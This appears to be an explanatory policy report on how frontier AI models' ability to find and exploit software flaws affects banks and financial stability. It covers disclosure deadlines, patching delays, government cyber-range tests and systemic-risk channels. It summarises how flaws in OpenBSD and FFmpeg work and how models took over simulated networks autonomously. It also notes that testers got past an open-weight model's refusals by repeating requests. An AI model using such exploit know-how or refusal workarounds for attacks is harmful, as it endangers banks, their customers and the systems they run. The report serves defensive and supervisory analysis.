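# Cyber risk to banks and markets from frontier AI models, and the roles of finance ministries and private firms

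## How banks' software is attacked, repaired and overseen

Cyber risk in finance is the danger that an attack on computer systems, or a failure in them, will let someone steal money or data or stop banks, payment systems or markets from working. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, changed this risk in 2026 because they can find errors in widely used software and devise ways to exploit them with little human help. Defenders can use the same models to find the errors first and repair them. Governments, AI developers, software makers and banks therefore have to decide who may use these models and who is told about the errors they find. Finance ministries seldom deal with software, but they have joined these discussions because so much of the financial system runs on the same programs.

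### What a bank runs on

Customers see only the top layer of a bank's technology, such as the app or the cash machine. The core systems beneath it hold accounts and record every payment, and some are decades old. They depend on databases, operating systems and networks, and part of this technology runs on computers rented from a cloud company. Every layer contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, frequently inside products that the bank bought from suppliers.

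Banks rely on financial market infrastructures, the shared systems that handle payments, clearing (working out what each side owes) and settlement (the final transfer) between institutions. Many large dollar payments travel over the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, euro payments over the TARGET services of the euro area's central banks, and sterling payments over the Bank of England's CHAPS. These systems are harder for a bank to replace than a software supplier. Technical faults interrupted CHAPS in 2023 and the TARGET services in February 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites both as evidence that an operational fault can spill into core markets.

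Banks also tend to depend on the same few software, cloud or AI suppliers, which is known as third-party concentration. An error in a popular product is therefore present at many banks at the same time. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, treats this as a source of systemic risk in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer function. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers and open-source components further down the chain.

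### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability, or software flaw, is an error that an attacker can use to gain access or cause damage. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Months can pass between the discovery of a flaw and the day a bank installs the patch, and an attacker may be able to use the flaw at any point in that time.

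Before a software flaw can be exploited or fixed, someone has to find it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) is a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It describes a legal market in which firms pay researchers "bug bounties" for reporting flaws, and a black market in which sellers offer zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers can use before a fix exists. If an attacker finds a flaw first, the bank has no fix to install and may not know where to look.

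Published flaws receive an identifier and a severity score of up to ten, and a score of nine or more is critical. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that the software industry and the number of people searching for flaws have also grown, so AI does not explain the whole rise.

An honest finder checks the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, but the checking is slow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described how one of its researchers confirmed a flaw that Claude had found in the Firefox browser, and two colleagues then confirmed it again. The team then sent it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, with a proposed patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that made the browser crash.

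By voluntary custom, someone who reports a flaw to the software's maker keeps the details secret for a disclosure period so that the maker can prepare a patch. For severe flaws this period is often as long as 90 days. The best-known version comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in other companies' products as well as Google's own. For over a decade its researchers had let makers set the timetable, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team then set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish the details whether or not a patch was ready. By July 2025 makers had met this deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team reported.

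Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports usually describe only one part of what an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. That argument was good when exploits took a lot of work to build, but it is weaker now that AI models can do much of that work.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason to shorten the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Project Zero is moving more gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Software makers had told the team that a sudden cut would expose unfixed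 flaws while makers were still speeding up repairs, and that some might stop trying to meet the deadline.

It is doubtful that repairs can keep up with the new deadlines. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were recent, and 3,225 had been sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. There was also a backlog at the earlier steps, as outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Claude models had produced. Some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day limit without being published, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

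Once released, a patch helps attackers as well as users, because it shows where the error was and lets an attacker build an exploit against everyone who has not yet installed it. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly do this in well under a day. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich has dropped the wait, arguing that attackers now learn the details from the patch almost at once and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has cut the delay from 45 days to 30. The disagreement matters to banks because they do their testing during those weeks. Silvanovich's argument is stronger if most attackers can get a model that reads patches well, but the delay still gives users some time against attackers who cannot.

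A bank may have to wait for a patch that already exists. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a patch ready but the companies that build the component into their products have not passed it on. If the component is open source, the patch is often public, so an attacker can study it while the bank waits for its supplier. Attackers can still use the flaw until the bank has tested the patch and installed it on every affected machine, and an intruder who got in earlier may remain inside afterwards.

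### Why banks patch slowly

Slow patching is common well beyond finance. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon. In 2025 organisations of all kinds fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cyber security agency defines as critical, down from 38% the year before. Exploiting vulnerabilities was also the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

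Banks have their own reasons for delaying software updates. Their payment and card systems run day and night, so an update that interrupts service has to wait for a maintenance window. Regulators also require every change to pass tests and a chain of approvals, because a bad change can do as much harm as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies alone more than $5 billion.

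Old systems are even harder to secure, because their designers often gave little thought to security and the maker may no longer issue patches. ORX, an association through which financial firms compare their operational risks, reports in *Vulnerability management* that participants at a 2026 forum of such firms complained that they had to "solve a 20-year problem in 6 months". A bank depends on suppliers to write patches for the software it has bought, and a small supplier or a volunteer project may be slower than the bank would like.

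The number of flaws adds to the delay. Banks rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and possible harm, and repair the worst first. Each flaw needs its own assessment, so this works when few are urgent. When many critical flaws arrive at once, the lesser ones go unrepaired for longer, and attackers can chain several of them into one serious attack. SouthState's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board*, advice from an American bank to other banks, concludes that a bank can keep to its patching timetable and still be open to attack.

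The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), the industry's main body for exchanging warnings, tells members to assume that an attack is under way or imminent and to allow hours or days for a repair, where they used to allow weeks. UK Finance, the trade association of British banks, warns that faster patching can wear out staff, outrun the capacity for testing and cause outages. Not all of the delay comes from caution, since FS-ISAC also has to tell its members to end long-standing exceptions for flaws that already have a patch.

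Since no timetable will close every gap, authorities increasingly emphasize operational resilience, an institution's ability to keep essential services running, or restore them, after a disruption. Adrian and colleagues recommend, for instance, that banks divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. These divisions are costly and difficult to build, but they also work against flaws that nobody has reported.

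### Who does what

Several public bodies share the oversight of all this, and the division differs from place to place.

| Role | United States | Euro area | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Treasury | National finance ministries | HM Treasury |
| Central bank | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks | Bank of England |
| Bank supervisor | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, state agencies | ECB for significant banks, national authorities for the rest | Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England); Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for conduct |
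| Cyber security agency | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | EU agency ENISA and national agencies | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |

A finance ministry is the government department for public finances and financial policy. It proposes laws and represents the financial sector within government, but it does not normally inspect a bank's computers. The supervisor, often a central bank or a separate agency, does that as part of checking whether individual banks operate safely. A supervisor can also be part of the finance ministry, as in the United States, where the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury. Central banks run or oversee the main payment systems and can lend to a sound bank that has run short of cash. The cyber security agency supplies technical knowledge to every sector, including finance.

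The euro area has no finance ministry, so a common position has to come from the ECB, EU bodies or agreement among governments. The ECB supervises the significant banks through Joint Supervisory Teams of its own staff and staff from the national authorities. In Britain, fewer bodies have to agree. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA issued a single statement on frontier AI, in which they told firms to prepare to repair flaws faster and in greater numbers. They referred firms to the NCSC for technical guidance. For contact with the industry, they named the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum in which British financial firms and authorities plan for disruptions.

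Private firms control most of the means of repairing software. The software maker writes the patch and the bank installs it. A supervisor can press a bank to install a patch sooner, but it has no such power over a volunteer who maintains an open-source library. Firms also have weak incentives to search shared code for flaws, because the firm that searches pays for the whole search while every other user of the code gains from the repair. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that firms may search too little, which they see as a direct reason for authorities to coordinate searches and the sharing of results.

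The growing number of vulnerability reports has also created demand for a clearinghouse, a body that collects the reports, removes duplicates, checks and ranks the rest, and coordinates fixes. Without one, a maintainer may get several reports of the same flaw from different finders and have to decide alone which report to deal with first.

AI developers are new to this arrangement. A developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws has to decide how to release it. It can limit the release to organisations that it has chosen or a government has approved, which is called controlled access. Another safeguard is pre-release testing, in which a government or outside evaluator examines the model before general release. Bank supervisors have little direct say in either, although the banks they oversee may depend on the outcome.

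### What changed in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. In some attempts, each model took over an entire cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing attacks and defences. Defenders had usually scheduled repairs on the assumption that skilled people would need a long time to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The ESRB judges that the time this gave defenders has shrunk from weeks to hours.

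## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors: what tests of their hacking ability show

Earlier Claude models could find flaws in software but almost never built a working exploit. Mythos Preview could do both, and it could join the pieces into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worried Anthropic's testers most before the restricted release, which the company named Project Glasswing. Other evaluators have since tested Mythos Preview and newer models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. By December 2026 two OpenAI models could take over a range that British government testers had designed to be hard to break into, typically for a few hundred dollars. Banks can draw only limited conclusions from this result, because the network was not a bank's and no security team was watching it.

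### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company's researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting errors. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote up any they found. A final copy filtered out false or trivial reports.

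The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When data goes missing between two computers, the receiver can report which ranges arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start, so an attacker could report a start about two billion places away from the real data. This made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow, so the range appeared to start both before the gap and after everything that had arrived. The system then deleted the only entry on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. An attacker could do this remotely and repeatedly.

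The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. That total is a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend, and many criminal groups could afford it.

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 for parts not yet assigned to a slice. An attacker can build a frame with that many slices, which ordinary video never has. FFmpeg then mistakes empty space for part of a slice and writes data where it should not. Testers had missed the flaw despite feeding FFmpeg millions of random files over many years to look for crashes. Carlini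 and colleagues doubt that an attacker could easily turn it into a working exploit. Still, banks depend on a great deal of heavily tested code, and the discovery weakens the assumption that such code is safe.

Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs inside web pages. When researchers asked it to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, so the test resembles an attack on someone who has not yet installed an update, as is usually the case for banks. Building exploits with the model also took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to run their own code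 on someone else's computer, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Mythos Preview did well on public benchmarks too. It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can exploit real software flaws. The newsletter Natural20 lists a score of 100% on Cybench, a set of 40 smaller hacking puzzles.

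Outsiders could check few of the zero-day claims at first, because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them in April. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sends the contractors the flaws that look most severe, so the rate may differ for the thousands they had not reviewed.

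Carlini and colleagues also concentrated their search on mistakes in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. A bank's own software can fail in other ways, for example by accepting a payment instruction that it should refuse, and no crash would reveal that. The model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on a shared computer, but could not build a working exploit for it.

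### How a cyber range test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took just over 10 minutes on one task that AISI thought would take a human expert about 12 hours.

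Each of these tasks tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder must move through a network from one machine to the next. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gives this lack of complexity as one reason the institute began building its own cyber ranges. Another was that capture-the-flag tasks seldom include the monitoring a defender would have.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The institute's staff planted vulnerabilities that form a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to controlling it completely. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, as if it had already broken in, and works without human help.

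The score is the number of steps the model completes. AISI normally runs the test ten times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and reports both the average score and the number of complete takeovers. It also plots the steps completed against the tokens used. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine what a run costs. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so some runs may have failed only because of it. An attacker with a larger budget could complete more steps.

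In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. A later version then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this was the same model, further along in development. Test results can therefore go out of date even when no new product is released.

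GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and attributes the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees the same pattern across the industry. If that is right, other developers will produce similar models whether or not they mean to, and restricting one model gives defenders only a limited head start.

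AISI also tries to measure how fast models are improving. It rates each of its smaller tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. The estimate is least reliable for the best models, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress on software tasks in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which supports the faster estimate.

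### The hardest range so far

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The network has separate user account systems for the offices, the administrators and the researchers, protective software on its machines, and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range differs from The Last Ones in having stronger defences and no deliberately planted way through them.

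The models started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. They had to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research system, which would give them control of the Windows machines in that system. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they received this goal and nothing else.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
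|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker could not count on matching that.

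How the models got in may matter more than how long they took. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Defenders often look for techniques they know from past attacks, which helps less against an attacker that can devise new ones.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI used versions of the models without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the public products. The protective software ran automatically, with no security team to investigate alarms or remove the intruder. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections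 appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines exposed to outside connections.

The router mistake is the most serious of these problems for judging whether a model can break in from outside, because it let the models skip that stage. It matters less for judging what an intruder could do once inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test the two situations separately in its next version of the range.

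AISI concluded that the results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI has given both Astra models for cyber security. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

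Another evaluator, Irregular, was more reserved about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could seriously endanger real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since a network with an unintended hole in its router is not fully hardened. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If evasion is also the weaker skill outside the laboratory, a bank's best chance of stopping such an attacker may be to detect it. But this inference rests on one evaluator's test, and newer models may do better.

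### What the results mean for a bank

The Last Ones and Zero Energy simulate ordinary business networks, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial one. None of the three contains a payment system or a ledger of customer accounts, so a supervisor has to infer from these tests how a bank would fare.

The best-supported conclusion is that once an attacker has a foothold in a small network with known weaknesses and no active defence, a frontier AI model can often take over the network alone, for less than the price of a day's work by a human expert. Some small banks may have networks like this, as may some of the suppliers on which larger banks depend. The Zero Energy result extends the conclusion to a network with good standard defences that nobody is monitoring.

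Large banks have security teams monitoring their networks, and a 15-hour run would give them time to notice strange logins and cut off the affected machines. The models in AISI's tests were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model instructed to avoid detection might work more slowly or fail more often, or it might be good at hiding, and AISI's range results don't show which.

A bank's network also differs from a test range in size and age. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up over decades. Thesis9 points out that its small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. A bank's old core systems may be unfamiliar to a model, and an attacker usually has no copy of software that the bank wrote for itself. In Anthropic's searches of open-source software, by contrast, the model could read all the source code.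 But much of what surrounds a bank's core systems is standard, including Windows accounts like those the models attacked in Zero Energy, and an intruder who controlled those accounts could use them to reach the rest of the bank's systems.

The range tests also stop before any financial harm would occur. In Zero Energy, the model succeeded once it obtained the administrator's password hash. A thief inside a bank would still have to reach the payment system, produce an instruction it accepts, and get past the staff and programs that check for fraud. Someone who only wants to stop payments has an easier task, because disabling the right machines would be enough, though the bank might then switch to backups. These last steps determine whether a break-in becomes a matter for financial authorities, and nobody has measured how well a frontier model performs them in a test of this kind.

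Other features of the tests understate the danger, which is why AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who could steer them past an obstacle or supply inside knowledge. It also expects better supporting software and bigger budgets to improve the results.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four developers reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's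 response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so it can no longer show which of two models is better or how fast models are improving. Cybench had reached this point by April, and Anthropic turned to searching for zero-days partly because its other tests had become too easy. The Last Ones followed within months. The Decoder reported that by summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole range. AISI limits its smaller tasks to 2.5 million tokens each because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend.

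A perfect score can also exaggerate what a model can do. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Some of the older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the lower score better indicates how well the model would exploit a flaw that nobody has written about yet. Zero-day searches avoid the problem of memorized flaws, but their results are harder to compare because each model is tested on different software and the easiest flaws disappear as developers fix them.

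Saturation leaves supervisors with less information when they most need it. Supervisors deciding how quickly banks should install patches want to see capability rising before it becomes dangerous. The Last Ones showed this rise for a while, because models that could not finish it still completed a measurable number of steps. Zero Energy gave little warning. AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. Building a range takes about as long as the doubling time AISI estimated for model capability in February, so a new range can be out of date by the time it is ready. The shortage of hard tests also affects governments that want to examine models before release, as the United States does under Executive Order 14409.

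Cost and time can still distinguish models after success rates reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer model did so at about two-fifths of the cost and in little more than a third of the time. Such savings would let an attacker try more targets. Testing whether the model would also succeed against a stronger defence requires a harder range. AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to future ranges, which would bring the tests closer to conditions in a large bank.

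### How far behind the open-weight models are

Safeguards and controlled access work only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available to everyone.

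AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in summer 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, matched Opus 4.6 on the smaller tasks, which put it four months behind. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives more weight to the smaller tasks because it has many of them and few ranges. But the range is closer to a real attack on a bank, so the longer lag may be more relevant to that risk.

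Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either version of Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. At these prices an attacker can afford many failed attempts for each success, so even a model well behind the frontier can be useful against a large number of poorly defended firms.

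If the delay had stayed the same, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026, and would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection, because its comparison does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The dates are still a useful planning assumption for banks, because replacing an old system or dividing up a network can easily take longer than seven months.

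## The European Systemic Risk Board's warning: how a software flaw could become a financial crisis

In March 2026 the ESRB rated cyber risk to the EU financial system "elevated", and in June raised the rating to "severe". Its press release of 7 July, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), accompanied an analytical note and the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The ESRB cannot order anyone to act, but its members include the central bankers and supervisors who can. Christine Lagarde, who chairs it and heads the ECB, has since called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

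Both documents describe how cheaper attacks could lead, step by step, to a loss of public confidence. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones, and neither document estimates how likely a crisis is.

### How the risk builds up inside a bank

An attack on a bank used to require people who could find a flaw, write an exploit, adapt it to the bank's systems and then move from machine to machine. Models can now do much of this work, so the ESRB expects groups that lacked the skills or the money to become a serious threat. In what it calls a fully automated attack, people connect several AI agents in a sequence, which then runs without them.

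Banks will have to spend more to protect themselves. Security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators have fixed costs that burden small institutions most. The ESRB warns that the weakest institutions may affect the stability of the rest.

If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw before anyone else does, the bank's monitoring tools have no record of what an attack through it looks like. The intruder may then stay undetected for months, copying data or preparing to disrupt several systems at once.

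Banks also have less time to react. Because models can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, some critical systems may have what the ESRB calls unpatchable time windows. Suppose a bank needs five days to test a patch, and an attacker needs one day to work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw. The bank is then open to attack for four days, even if its staff make no mistakes.

When many urgent patches arrive together, a bank has to leave some flaws open or cut short its testing and risk crashing its own systems. A large number of flaws could therefore cause outages even at banks that nobody has attacked. A bank faces a similar choice during an attack. A program that instantly cuts off suspicious machines may stop a vital service, but waiting for a person to decide gives the intruder more time. Suppliers are under pressure too. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber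 crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

### Why simultaneous attacks are the main danger

All this could happen at one bank without endangering the others. The ESRB observes that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping. If attacks become cheaper, there could be so many separate breaches that some coincide. Or one flaw in widely used software could let attackers into many banks at once.

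Adrian and colleagues, whose IMF note gives their own views and not the Fund's, are more worried about shared software. They argue that AI adds few new kinds of attack, and that the danger is how quickly attackers can use the same weakness against many institutions. If they are right, a bank's existing defences are still useful, but the bank can no longer safely assume that other banks will be working normally while it recovers.

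They also distinguish shared software from shared suppliers. If twenty banks each run their own copy of a database program, each can protect itself by installing the patch. But if they all rent a service from one cloud company, only that company can repair it, though a bank can prepare for a failure by arranging a substitute.

A simple calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that each of twenty banks has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year (an invented figure). If the breaches are independent, the number of banks breached, X, follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more is

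$$P(X \ge 5)=\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{20-k}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. Now suppose that all twenty run one shared component, that an attacker has a 2% chance of breaching it, and that this is the only way in. A breach of the component opens every bank, so the chance of five or more is 2%, some 500 times higher.

| | Independent breaches | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
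| Chance that a particular bank suffers a breach | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of banks breached in a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with no breach anywhere | 67% | 98% |
| Chance that five or more banks suffer a breach | 0.004% | 2% |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. The record of past incidents could even mislead the supervisor, because there are more years without any incident when banks share a component. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a system with shared software is safe.

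If AI made attacks cheaper and doubled each bank's risk to 4%, the chance of five or more independent breaches would, by the same arithmetic, rise about 25-fold to roughly 0.1%. That would still be far below the 4% chance of the shared component failing.

Banks can reduce the danger by containing breaches, but they have to be very good at it. Suppose again that the component's risk is 2%, and that each bank independently has a 50% chance of stopping an attacker who comes through it. The chance that five or more banks fail to stop the attacker is still almost 2%. If each bank had a 90% chance of stopping the attacker, that figure would fall to about 0.09%. Real banks lie somewhere between the table's two columns because they share some components and not others, but nobody knows exactly where. A breach also may not stop a bank from operating, and a stoppage may not lead to a crisis.

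### From a stopped system to a run on banks

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, an ECB study of November 2026, identifies interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence as the ways an attack can spread. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports that the study also warns of attacks that start outside banking, at a technology supplier that many banks share.

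Interrupted operations become a financial problem because banks pay one another largely with money they receive the same day. For example, a bank that has to pay out €1 billion today and expects to receive €900 million needs only €100 million of its own cash if the incoming money arrives in time. If a cyberattack stops the banks that owe it money from paying, it may need the full €1 billion. It can hold back its own payments, but then the banks waiting for them run short as well. A bank that can receive payments but not send them also collects cash that the others need.

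This is liquidity strain, in which a bank may own more than it owes but still lack the cash to pay on time. A central bank can lend to it against collateral such as government bonds, but this works less well if the attack has also stopped the system the bank would use to transfer the bonds.

Financial markets can spread the trouble to firms whose own computers are working. Clearing houses require traders to post cash against possible losses, and a payment delayed by a broken system can look to others like a refusal to pay. Many investors also buy bonds with short-term loans that they have to keep renewing. If they cannot renew them, they may have to sell the bonds, which pushes down prices and leads to more demands for cash. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that investors who borrow heavily and react quickly to news are a growing presence in government bond markets.

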